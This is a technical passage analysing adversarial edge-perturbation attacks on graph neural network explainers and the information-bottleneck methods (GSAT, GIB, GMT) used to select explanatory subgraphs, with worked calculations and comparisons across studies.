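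However, two randomly chosen edges were enough to replace more than four of PGExplainer's ten explanatory edges, so targeting added only 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for GNNExplainer. An attacker who knows less about the explainer also does less damage. When Li, Pang and colleagues replaced the explainer's true loss with a generic substitute, the attack replaced 42.5% of GNNExplainer's edges and 49.0% of PGExplainer's, which is 8 and 4 points above random. They describe this weaker attack as much better than their baselines, but on Mutag its advantage over random is small. A simple baseline attack that uses the explainer's mask values did just as well against GNNExplainer (42.4%) and better against PGExplainer (55.6%).

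It's also hard to tell how close 64.8% is to a complete loss of the original explanation, because two random selections of ten edges from the same graph will share some edges by chance. Wang, Yin and colleagues list an average of about 31 edges for a Mutag molecule, and at that size two random selections would differ in 68% of their edges. Li, Pang and colleagues list 97 edges, which would raise the difference to 90%. A molecule of about 30 atoms can't have 97 bonds, so they probably count each bond in both directions and link every atom to itself, which would make about 92. If the graph has 31 edges, an explanation after the attack has little more in common with the original than a random selection would.

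### Accuracy against a known answer

An explanation can change without getting worse, so the number of replaced edges alone doesn't measure harm. Li, Geisler and colleagues compared explanations with the ground truth before and after an attack they call GXAttack. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the graph, the GNN and the explainer to represent the worst case. They attacked PGExplainer, partly because its explanations were the least unstable in an earlier benchmark.

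The task was to classify single nodes in synthetic graphs, each made of many joined motifs. An explanation consisted of the top 25% of edges, and its accuracy was the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the selected edges that belong to the ground truth, $FP$ the selected edges that don't, and $FN$ the ground-truth edges the explainer missed. If the ground truth has six edges and the explainer selects five, four of them correct, its accuracy is $4/(4+1+2) = 0.57$.

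One of the datasets, Syn2, has about 299 nodes and contains 50 house motifs. The table gives the results there, averaged over five trials.

| Change to the graph | Edges changed | Explanation accuracy | Labels changed | Average change in the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.641 | – | – |
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% | 0.140 |
| Random flips anywhere | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% | 0.009 |
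| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% | 0.210 |

GXAttack removed 42% of PGExplainer's accuracy with fewer than six flips, while 15 random flips removed almost none. Across all seven datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by 27% to 42% with at most about seven flips, and changed no more than 0.2% of labels. A longer search did more damage on Syn2, where tripling the number of steps raised the loss of accuracy from 0.269 to 0.364.

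The attack preserved labels but moved the probability of the predicted class by 0.14 on average, about 15 times as much as random flips did, so it evidently changed the evidence that the model relies on. Some of the change in the explanations may accurately reflect that. The attack worked less well on nodes that the model classified with a probability above 0.9, where there was less room to shift the prediction. PGExplainer's accuracy on these nodes was also lower before the attack, so it could not fall as far.

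Li, Geisler and colleagues then gave the graphs altered for PGExplainer to other explainers. In a single run on Syn2, all the explainers with good accuracy on the clean graph lost a lot of it:

| Explainer | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer (the target) | 0.648 | 0.347 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 |
| GradCAM | 0.708 | 0.397 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.713 | 0.394 |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 |
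| Random choice of edges | 0.170 | 0.096 |

GNN-LRP divides the prediction among walks through the graph, and SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs. Integrated Gradients and PGM-Explainer are not in the table because they scored below random choice even on the clean graph, so their results under attack are uninformative.

The explainer in the last row picks edges at random, so an attack can't mislead it, yet its accuracy fell by 44%, the same proportion as GNNExplainer's. Part of the fall in the other rows must therefore come from how accuracy is scored. A likely reason is that the attack adds edges around the node. A quarter of a larger neighbourhood contains more edges, and most of the extra ones count as false positives.

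A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. If ground-truth edges make up a share $r$ of the edges near the node, choosing a quarter of those edges at random gives an accuracy of about

$$J_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.25\,r}{0.25 + 0.75\,r}$$

The random explainer's score of 0.170 on the clean graph corresponds to an $r$ of 0.35, and its 0.096 on the attacked graph to an $r$ of 0.135, so the attack would have made the neighbourhood about 2.6 times as large. An explainer that ranked every ground-truth edge first would then score 0.72 on the clean graph, because a quarter of the edges isn't enough to cover the whole motif. It would score 0.54 on the attacked graph, where a quarter is more than the motif needs. The best explainers score about 0.71 on the clean graph, close to that maximum, but just under 0.40 on the attacked graph, well below it. By this estimate, a little over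 half of the lost accuracy comes from the drop in the maximum possible score and the rest from worse rankings. The split is approximate because the calculation treats all nodes as alike and assumes that the attack leaves the motif's edges in place. The damage to the explainers is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

### Why random noise looks harmful in one study and harmless in another

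The random changes in the three studies have little in common beyond being random.

| | Wang, Yin and colleagues | Li, Pang and colleagues | Li, Geisler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | BA-3Motifs | Mutag | Syn2 |
| Task | Classify a graph | Classify a graph | Classify a node |
| Average number of nodes | 22 | 30 | 299 |
| Random changes | 20% of edges | 2 edges | 15 edges |
| Score | $F_{NS}$ | Share of explanatory edges replaced | Accuracy against the ground truth |
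| Result of random changes | 31% fall | 35% to 45% replaced | 0.641 → 0.638 |

The damage depends a good deal on the amount of noise. The 15 flips on Syn2 are between 1.5% and 3% of its edges, depending on whether the listed total of 970 counts each edge once or twice. Wang, Yin and colleagues also tried lower noise ratios, which did little harm on BA-3Motifs. The six explainers' average loss of $F_{NS}$ was 0.004 at 5% noise and 0.02 at 10%. It rose to 0.08 at 15% and 0.16 at 20%, then levelled off, reaching 0.19 at 30%. In the datasets of Li, Geisler and colleagues, 15 random flips did more harm in the smallest graph, where they affect a much larger share of the edges, than in the largest. They lowered accuracy by 0.038 in the smallest graph, which has about 59 nodes, and by 0.000 in the largest, which has about 1,018.

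But even a small percentage of noise does damage on some datasets. On Mutag, 5% noise amounts to one or two bonds per molecule, and it lowered the six explainers' scores by an average of 0.09, from around 0.5 on clean graphs. This is consistent with Li, Pang and colleagues' result on the same dataset, where two random changes replaced 35% to 45% of the explanatory edges.

The location of the noise matters at least as much, and how much it matters depends on the task. Every edge can influence the label of a whole graph, but in a two-layer GNN only nearby edges can influence the label of a node. A node in Syn2 has about three neighbours, and if each of those has two more, ten of the 299 nodes are within two hops of the node, including itself. If the random flips choose pairs of nodes uniformly, each has about a 7% chance of touching one of the ten, so only about one of the 15 flips reaches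 the relevant part of the graph. The rewiring baseline makes 16 random changes near the node, and accuracy falls to 0.045. Both sets of changes were random, so the 15 flips were harmless because of their distance from the node. However, a fifth of the labels also changed under rewiring, so the corruption was not minor.

Noise can also delete edges that belong to the correct explanation. Li, Pang and colleagues protect these edges, but Wang, Yin and colleagues describe no such protection. If all the flips in the latter study were deletions, a house motif with six edges would remain intact under 20% noise with probability $0.8^6 = 0.26$. Keeping only graphs with unchanged predictions removes the worst cases, but a model that recognises a motif by one corner would still predict the same label if the rest of the motif were deleted. Some of the fall in $F_{NS}$ may therefore come from graphs that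 no longer contain a good explanation.

The scores also change for different reasons. If the noise adds redundant evidence and the explainer keeps returning the original motif, only $F_{NS}$ falls. If the explainer instead swaps one redundant group for another, the share of replaced edges is high, but $F_{NS}$ may not change.

The studies suggest that sparse errors scattered over a large graph will rarely disturb the explanation for one node, while a single wrong bond can matter in a small molecule. A graph's size protects much less against a deliberate attack. Li, Pang and colleagues also attacked explanations on a network of Amazon products, changing ten edges in graphs that averaged 126,036 edges. Random changes replaced 7.7% of the edges in PGExplainer's explanations, and targeted changes replaced 36.1%.

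### GNNExplainer's variation between runs

GNNExplainer fits a new mask every time it runs, and standard implementations start from random values, so two runs on the same graph can return different edges. When explanations are compared before and after a change to the graph, the measured damage includes this variation.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, introduced XGNNCert, a method that certifies how many explanatory edges survive a limited attack. When choosing explainers to build on, they tested GNNExplainer and found that its explanations differed significantly between runs. They therefore excluded it and used PGExplainer, ReFine and GSAT, which they considered stable. This finding raises a problem for their 2024 attack study, which lists GNNExplainer's learning process as deterministic and does not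 report how much its explanations vary when the graph stays the same.

The results on the Amazon network suggest that GNNExplainer's explanations vary substantially between runs. Ten random edge changes in this network of 126,036 edges replaced 21.1% of GNNExplainer's explanatory edges, nearly three times as many as for PGExplainer. So few changes would be unlikely to have that effect if GNNExplainer otherwise returned the same result each time. The simple attack that uses mask values replaced fewer edges, 17.6%. If both figures consist mainly of variation between runs, it isn't surprising that the informed attack did no better than random changes.

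On Mutag, GNNExplainer's random baseline of 34.55% is a rough upper limit on how much its explanations vary between runs on the same graph, as long as adding or removing two edges doesn't make the explainer more consistent. That variation could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the baseline. It can't explain PGExplainer's higher baseline of 44.66% in the same way, because PGExplainer's trained scoring network always gives the same graph the same scores. Unless PGExplainer was retrained between the two explanations, the two random edges caused the difference. Small molecules seem to be sensitive to random edges, whatever the explainer.

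Variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap between random and targeted changes for GNNExplainer, since both figures include it, but it may have widened the gap. The attack keeps whichever of several candidate graphs changes the explanation most, and if results vary from run to run, chance will tend to inflate the largest change. Li, Pang and colleagues describe no such selection for the random baseline. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on the clean graph and on each attacked graph would separate the variation between runs from the effect of the attack.

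This problem affects GXAttack's results less, because GXAttack compares each explanation with a fixed ground truth rather than an earlier run. Variation between runs therefore lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked graphs. This makes GNNExplainer's fall from 0.711 to 0.397 better evidence that targeted edges harm it, even allowing for the part of the fall that comes from the score.

### How far the results apply to current explainers

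The standard explainers in these tests date from 2022 or earlier, but they were still in use in 2025, when Li, Pang and colleagues built XGNNCert on top of three of them. The same paper reused the two-edge attack to test more recent defences, but its five authors also designed that attack, so this isn't an independent replication. The closest thing to one is the agreement between the two attack studies of 2024. Separate groups worked at the same time, with different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, different tasks and different scores. Both found that a few targeted edges do far more harm than random ones, and that the harm carries over to explainers the attacker had not targeted.

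The percentages shouldn't be applied to newer explainers, because they depend on the dataset, the number of edges in the explanation and the attack budget. Li, Pang and colleagues found that their attacks replace a larger share of a short explanation than of a long one, and that changing more edges does more damage. A newer method that still scores the edges of the corrupted graph and keeps the highest-scoring ones has the same weakness at the cut-off, but only a test on that method can show how easily an attacker can exploit it.

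## How does the information bottleneck choose an explanatory subgraph?

Explainers based on the information bottleneck limit how much information the explanatory subgraph carries about the full graph. Standard explainers instead limit the subgraph's size, either with a penalty that is the same for every edge or with a number of edges, $k$, chosen in advance. In principle, limiting information should remove false edges unrelated to the prediction, however many there are and wherever they lie.

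### Keeping only what predicts the target

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000 as a general principle for compressing data. Given an input $X$ and a target $Y$, the aim is to find a compressed version $Z$ of the input that is informative about $Y$ but carries as little information about $X$ as possible:

$$\min_Z \; -MI(Z, Y) + \beta\, MI(Z, X)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes information that $Z$ keeps about the input. Suppose the input is two independent fair coin flips and the target is the first flip. Each flip carries $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. At $\beta = 0.5$, keeping both flips gives $-0.693 + 0.5 \cdot 1.386 = 0$, and keeping neither also gives 0. Keeping only the first gives $-0.693 + 0.5 \cdot 0.693 = -0.347$, which is the minimum. If $\beta$ is above 1, keeping nothing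 is best, because $Z$ can't carry more information about the target than about the input it comes from.

The graph information bottleneck (GIB) adapts the information bottleneck to graphs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, applied it to the vectors that a GNN computes for its nodes. The usual derivation requires independent examples, but nodes in a graph influence each other, so they assume instead that a node depends only on nodes within a few hops. At each layer, their models sample the neighbours that send messages to a node, and compress both this sampled structure and the node vectors. They report that their two models improved classification accuracy by up to 31.3% and 34.0% on adversarially perturbed graphs. These figures describe the predictions of a model trained with the bottleneck, so they don't show that the bottleneck makes explanations of an ordinary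 GNN robust.

Yu and colleagues took the step towards explanation in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (2021), where the compressed object is a subgraph. With the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ as the target, the objective becomes

$$\min_{G_S \subset G} \; -MI(\hat{y}, G_S) + \beta\, MI(G, G_S)$$

The prediction term, $-MI(\hat{y}, G_S)$, favors subgraphs that indicate what the model predicted. The compression term, $\beta\,MI(G, G_S)$, favors subgraphs that reveal little about the graph they came from. Both terms are averages over a distribution of graphs, because a single fixed graph has no uncertainty to reduce. The explainer therefore learns one rule for many graphs, as PGExplainer does.

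An explainer can lower the compression term, $MI(G, G_S) = H(G_S) - H(G_S \mid G)$, by reducing $H(G_S)$ or raising $H(G_S \mid G)$. If it always returns the same subgraph for the same graph, $H(G_S \mid G)$ is zero, so it can only reduce $H(G_S)$. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, point out that Yu and colleagues' method works this way and so tends to return small subgraphs, because there are fewer of them and their maximum entropy is therefore lower. Their method, GSAT, raises $H(G_S \mid G)$ by choosing edges at random. A large subgraph can then carry little information about $G$ if most of its edges are there by chance.

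### Two bounds that make the objective computable

Neither term is computable for real graphs. The prediction term requires the true probability of each prediction given a subgraph, over all the graphs that could have produced that subgraph. The compression term requires the overall frequency of every possible subgraph. Variational bounds replace both unknown distributions with chosen ones and use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to account for the error. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

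$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality $\log t \le t - 1$, which gives $-\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum P \log (Q/P) \le \sum (Q - P) = 0$. The divergence isn't symmetric. If $P$ gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $Q$ gives each 0.5, then $\text{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.37 nats but $\text{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.51.

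The bound on the prediction term starts from the definition of mutual information and brings in a classifier $P_\theta$ that outputs a probability for each label:

$$
\begin{aligned}
MI(\hat{y}, G_S) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\hat{y} \mid G_S)}{P(\hat{y})}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid G_S)}{P(\hat{y})}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(P(\hat{y} \mid G_S)\,\|\,P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid G_S)\big)\right] \\
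&\ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid G_S)\right] + H(\hat{y})
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $P_\theta$ inside the logarithm. The third drops the divergence, which can't be negative, and uses $-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\hat{y})] = H(\hat{y})$. Changing the sign gives $-MI(\hat{y}, G_S) \le -\mathbb{E}[\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid G_S)] - H(\hat{y})$. The entropy $H(\hat{y})$ doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the explainer only has to minimise the cross-entropy, the same loss that GNNExplainer uses. (Wang, Yin and colleagues print the entropy with a plus sign in their version for V-InFoR, but a constant has no effect on training.)

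For the compression term, let $P_\phi(G_S \mid G)$ be the explainer's distribution over subgraphs. A fixed distribution $Q(G_S)$, called the prior, takes the place of the unknown overall frequency $P(G_S)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
MI(G, G_S) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_\phi(G_S \mid G)}{P(G_S)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_\phi(G_S \mid G)}{Q(G_S)}\right] - \text{KL}\big(P(G_S)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big) \\
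&\le \mathbb{E}_G\left[\text{KL}\big(P_\phi(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two bounds and leaving out the constant gives a loss that a computer can minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid G_S)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_G\left[\text{KL}\big(P_\phi(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\right]$$

Each bound is loose by the divergence dropped in deriving it. Suppose 90% of the graphs that yield a certain subgraph have the prediction "mutagenic", but the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6 when given the subgraph alone. For this subgraph, the bound on the prediction term is off by 0.23 nats. Training the classifier along with the explainer can close this gap, but a post-hoc explainer has to use the existing model as its classifier, so the gap remains.

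### Sampling edges without losing the gradient

GSAT and V-InFoR both treat each edge as a separate coin flip with its own bias, known as a Bernoulli variable. If $p_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$, then

$$P_\phi(G_S \mid G) = \prod_{e \in G_S} p_e \prod_{e \in G \setminus G_S} (1 - p_e)$$

If three edges have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the subgraph with only the first two has a probability of $0.9 \cdot 0.9 \cdot (1 - 0.1) \approx 0.73$. Independence simplifies the divergence to a sum over edges, but it also prevents the explainer from representing choices such as "all of this nitro group or all of that one". If each of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds in two nitro groups has a probability of 0.5, a sample contains both bonds of one group and neither bond of the other in only 2 of 16 cases.

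Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in $p_e$. A sampled edge is either 0 or 1, and a small change in its probability usually leaves the outcome as it was, so the gradient is zero. The continuous relaxation that Wang, Yin and colleagues use replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_e = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a_e}{\tau}\right), \qquad a_e = \log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$$

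Here $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on anything the explainer learns, so $w_e$ is a smooth function of $a_e$ and gradients can pass through it. GSAT uses an equivalent method, the Gumbel-softmax trick.

For an edge with $p_e = 0.9$, $a_e$ is 2.20. A draw of $u = 0.3$ gives a weight of 0.79 at $\tau = 1$ and more than 0.9999 at $\tau = 0.1$. At any temperature, the weight is above 0.5 exactly when $u$ is above 0.1, which happens nine times out of ten. Lower temperatures push the weights closer to 0 or 1, like the absent and present edges of a real graph, but they weaken most gradients. In this example, the derivative of $w_e$ with respect to $a_e$ falls from 0.16 at $\tau = 1$ to about 0.00001 at $\tau = 0.1$.

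### GSAT

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) combines these parts in one network. A GNN first encodes the full graph. For each edge, a small network converts the vectors of the two endpoints into a probability $p_e$, and GSAT samples the edge's weight from this probability. The same GNN encodes the weighted graph and predicts the label. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, so the classifier and the edge probabilities adapt to each other. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest $p_e$.

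Miao and colleagues use the true label as GSAT's target, whereas a post-hoc explainer uses an existing model's prediction. They train GSAT from scratch or by fine-tuning a trained GNN. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the explanation describes the fine-tuned model. They found that fine-tuning almost never reduced accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can rely on different edges. Anyone who must explain the decisions of a model already in use would have to replace it with the fine-tuned one or accept that the explanation is about a different model.

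On clean graphs, GSAT found the ground-truth edges very reliably. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability (in percent) that a randomly chosen ground-truth edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, so guessing gives 50. On Mutag, GSAT reached 99.6 when trained from scratch and 97.8 after fine-tuning, against 62.0 for GNNExplainer and 60.9 for PGExplainer. Part of the gap depends on which trained model the post-hoc methods explain. Miao and colleagues trained a new model for each of ten runs, while Luo and colleagues had reported 87.3 for PGExplainer with a selected model. The comparison also favours GSAT because its classifier was trained on sampled subgraphs, while the models that the post-hoc methods explain were not.

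The random sampling matters as much as the penalty. Miao and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the method on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset in which the base graph correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the version with the weakest correlation, the AUC fell from 80 to 66 without the penalty, and to 60 when each edge had a fixed weight of $p_e$ instead of being sampled. This is probably because an irrelevant edge with a fixed weight of 0.7 still passes its message every time, and later layers can scale the message back up. If the edge is instead dropped at random in 30% of passes, the classifier can't recover the message in those passes.

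### The penalty for one edge

GSAT's prior also gives every edge an independent probability, $r$, which is the same for all edges. The divergence for one edge is then

$$p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, an edge kept with probability 0.9 adds $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.368$ nats to the KL penalty, and an edge kept with probability 0.5 adds nothing. GSAT's default is $r = 0.7$.

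| Probability of keeping the edge | Cost with $r = 0.5$ | Cost with $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.357 |

With the default prior of 0.7, setting an edge's probability of being kept to 0 incurs more than three times the penalty of setting it to 1. The penalty discourages certainty in either direction rather than favouring small subgraphs, so an edge with no effect on the prediction ends up with a probability of 0.7, not 0. Miao and colleagues found that priors between 0.5 and 0.9 often worked best, and that values near 0, which do favour small subgraphs, tended to give worse or more variable explanations.

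The penalty also ignores how the edges connect. With a prior of 0.5, ten edges at 0.9 cost 3.68 nats whether they form one ring or lie scattered across the molecule. This helps with scattered corruption, where a size penalty works badly. Suppose that raising an edge's probability lowers the prediction loss at a constant rate $b$. The penalty's slope is $\log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}$, so the two effects balance when

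$$\log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

In the earlier example, ten false edges each reduced the prediction loss by 0.03, and a size penalty of 0.05 per edge eliminated all ten. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.5, the KL penalty would give each of them a score of 0.65, above the 0.5 of irrelevant edges. The unrelated edge that reduced the loss by 0.06 would score 0.77. An edge's score therefore increases smoothly with its usefulness, with no threshold below which the edge is removed.

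But users want a subgraph, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. Miao and colleagues rank the edges by $p_e$ and take the top ones, "given a certain budget if needed". GIB removes the size limit from training, but selecting the top $k$ edges brings it back afterwards, along with the problem of near-ties at the cut-off.

*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies GIB compression to the vector that represents the subgraph, rather than to its edges. Assuming that this vector follows a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance reduces the divergence to half the squared length of its mean, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$. This takes less computation, but it constrains the vector as a whole without penalizing any particular edge.

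### Which added edges compression can remove

The argument that GIB defends against corruption is strongest for an added edge that doesn't affect the model's prediction. The edge's probability then has no effect on the prediction loss, so only the penalty pulls it to the prior. The added edge stays out of the explanation as long as enough genuine edges score above the prior.

GIB can still select an added edge if the model relies on it. In the averaging example, the output depended most on the edge to the new neighbour with value 5, so GIB would give that edge a high probability. The objective's target $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction on the corrupted graph, and the objective doesn't include the clean graph, so it can't distinguish a false edge that supports the prediction from a genuine one.

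The analogy with Wu and colleagues' robust models breaks down here because they train a classifier to predict the true label. An attacker's edge usually carries no information about that label, so compression favors discarding it. But the edge can be highly informative about what an already trained model will predict, and an explainer has to preserve that information. Wang, Yin and colleagues want the explanation to keep such edges under severe corruption. Under minor corruption they want the added edges left out, and GIB can do that only if the model doesn't use them.

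Redundant evidence is a third case, and the result depends on $\beta$. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and the model is almost certain of "mutagenic" if at least one is present but gives that label a probability of only 0.1 if both are missing. For simplicity, assume the explainer keeps or drops each group as a unit, with keep probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a prior of 0.5. The expected prediction loss is $2.3\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. With strong compression ($\beta = 1$), the total loss has one minimum, where both probabilities are 0.68. With weak compression ($\beta = 0.1$), one probability goes to almost 1 and the other stays at 0.5. Either group can be the one with the higher score, and both choices are equally good, so the explanation can switch between them as it can under a size penalty. Stronger compression can therefore make explanations of redundant evidence more stable, but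 it also brings every score closer to the prior.

Corruption can also reach the scores without going through the sampled subgraph. Like PGExplainer, GSAT computes each $p_e$ from node vectors of the full graph, so a false edge can change the scores of other edges even if its own probability is low. The penalty limits how much information the subgraph carries about the graph, but it doesn't clean the explainer's input. V-InFoR adds a separate module to do that.

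A low $MI(G, G_S)$ doesn't guarantee stability either, because it is an average over graphs. If an explainer always returns one of two subgraphs, the mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large the graphs are. A single added edge could still switch the explanation from one subgraph to the other.

### Subgraphs that only encode the label

In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) raise the more basic objection that a subgraph can be optimal under GIB and explain nothing, because it works as a code for the label. For example, an explainer could return a single carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and an empty subgraph for every other one. Anyone who knew the code could recover the label perfectly but would learn nothing else about the molecule from the subgraph.

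GIB can even give the code a better score than the right answer. Suppose that half of all molecules are mutagenic, and that half of the mutagenic ones contain an NO₂ group and the other half an NH₂ group. If we ignore where the group is attached, an explainer that returns the group reveals both the label (0.693 nats) and which group is present, for a total of 1.040 nats about the molecule. The code reveals only the label. At $\beta = 0.5$, the objective, which GIB minimises, is $-0.693 + 0.520 = -0.173$ for the group and $-0.347$ for the code.

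Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues states the problem in general. It applies to tasks that they call statistically degraded, in which some function $h$ of the graph contains all the graph's information about the label. For any such task and any positive weight on the prediction term, some explainer minimises the GIB objective with an output that depends on the graph only through $h(G)$. Every task with a deterministic label meets the condition, including post-hoc explanation, where the target is the label that a fixed model computes from the graph. A task with a random label can fail it, for instance if the label copies one binary feature with some probability and a second, independent feature otherwise.

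The minimisation in the theorem restricts the expected number of edges in the explanation, but does not explicitly require those edges to come from $G$. If they must, a code that depends only on the label has to use subgraphs that every graph with that label contains. Such subgraphs are easy to find for organic molecules, because nearly all of them have a carbon–carbon bond, but in other datasets the only shared subgraph may be the empty one or a single edge.

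Miao and colleagues also have a theorem, and it seems to say the opposite. They prove that if a subgraph $G_S^*$ determines the label, then $G_S^*$ is an optimal solution for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Their proof rewrites the objective so that, apart from a constant, only two penalties remain:

$$(1-\beta)\,MI(G, Y \mid G_S) + \beta\, MI(G, G_S \mid Y)$$

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero for $G_S^*$. The first is zero because the rest of the graph adds nothing about the label once $G_S^*$ is known. The second is zero only if the label also determines the subgraph, so Miao and colleagues assume an invertible relationship, with exactly one subgraph for each label. Mutag violates this assumption because both NO₂ and NH₂ indicate mutagenicity. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that $G_S^*$ is *an* optimal solution. A code for the label can be equally optimal,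 so the two theorems don't contradict each other.

Miao and colleagues use their theorem to argue that GSAT can remove spurious correlations, but Yin and colleagues write that GIB alone does not guarantee a purely causal subgraph. Their example is molecular weight, which correlates with toxicity without causing it. They add a term to the objective so that the rest of the graph can also predict the target and the selected subgraph doesn't have to contain everything predictive. This makes sense for learning about toxicity, but if the goal is to explain a model that relies on weight, removing that cue would make the explanation less faithful.

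To discourage such codes, Huang and colleagues replace the uncertainty $H(Y \mid G_S)$ in the objective with the cross-entropy between the label and $f(G_S)$, the output of the unchanged model on the subgraph. In their implementation, the label is the model's own prediction on the full graph. A lone carbon–carbon bond then works as a code only if the model happens to classify it as mutagenic. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already use this cross-entropy, which earlier work justified as a convenient approximation to the mutual information. Huang and colleagues argue that it is the better objective because the exact mutual information permits codes.

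This conflicts with one of Miao and colleagues' main reasons for joint training. They argue that a model trained on full graphs may classify subgraphs badly, so $f(G_S)$ underestimates what a subgraph reveals about the label and can steer the explainer to the wrong edges. Training the classifier with the explainer solves this, but it also lets the explainer encode the label in its choice of subgraph, in a way the classifier learns to decode. For explaining a given model, Huang and colleagues have the better argument, because evidence that only a different classifier can use doesn't account for the model's prediction. However, their remedy doesn't remove Miao and colleagues' concern. A model can also give a confident label to a meaningless fragment unlike its training data, and that fragment would pass the test.

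It is unclear how often explainers learn a code in practice. GSAT's high AUC on Mutag shows that it didn't learn one there, despite joint training. Yu and colleagues' method did worse when Miao and colleagues tested it on MNIST-75sp, a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs. Its classifier identified 93% of the digits from the selected subgraphs, but the AUC of the selection was 51, about the same as guessing. A code would produce this result, but the method may instead have kept useful background, since the background around a digit also shows its shape. Huang and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question. Their explainer, which combines several scoring networks to handle labels with more than one motif, had an AUC of 92 on Mutag, compared with 84 for PGExplainer. But PGExplainer already uses the cross-entropy, so the improvement can't be due to the new objective.

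### One weighted graph in place of many subgraphs

The edge probabilities have a further problem, which Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, identify in GSAT and similar methods. If $p_e$ is the probability of keeping an edge, the prediction should be the average of the classifier's outputs over all the subgraphs that the explainer might sample:

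$$F(p; G) = \sum_{G_S \subseteq G} f(G_S) \prod_{e \in G_S} p_e \prod_{e \in G \setminus G_S} (1-p_e)$$

A graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subgraphs, too many to evaluate. According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods instead run the classifier once, on a "soft" graph in which each edge $e$ is weighted by its probability $p_e$ of being included. This graph is the average subgraph under these probabilities, but the classifier's output on it generally differs from its average output over the subgraphs.

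Suppose one unit in the classifier computes $\text{ReLU}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)$, so that it responds only if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group are present. If each bond has a probability of 0.4, both are present in 16% of samples and the average output is 0.16. On the soft graph, the output is $\text{ReLU}(0.4 + 0.4 - 1) = 0$. A slight increase in either probability leaves the output at zero, so this unit provides no gradient to raise either bond's score, even though the two bonds matter together.

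Chen and colleagues prove that the two quantities also differ for a GNN without non-linear functions if it has more than one layer. In a two-layer network, a message can travel along an edge and back again. If the edge has a probability of 0.5, that round trip is possible in half of the samples, but its weight on the soft graph is $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$.

The criticism applies less exactly to GSAT's training than the formula suggests, because Miao and colleagues draw new random weights in every pass. Those weights are still fractions, though, so the classifier receives a weighted graph. Chen and colleagues also found that, on BA-2motif and Mutag, GSAT's predictions responded less to small changes in the extracted subgraph than those of a simulated average over subgraphs.

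Their alternative, GMT, runs the classifier on randomly sampled subgraphs and averages the results while it learns the edge probabilities. It then freezes the part that scores the edges and trains a new classifier without sampling. Across 12 benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% over the best earlier methods in both interpretability and prediction. Those benchmarks test how well GMT explains and predicts, but its edge scores could still change if the graph is corrupted.

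Post-hoc explainers that learn a mask have the same mismatch, because they optimise fractional weights but return whole edges. If the approximation shifts two edge scores by more than the gap between them, it can reverse their order at the cut-off, even on an uncorrupted graph.

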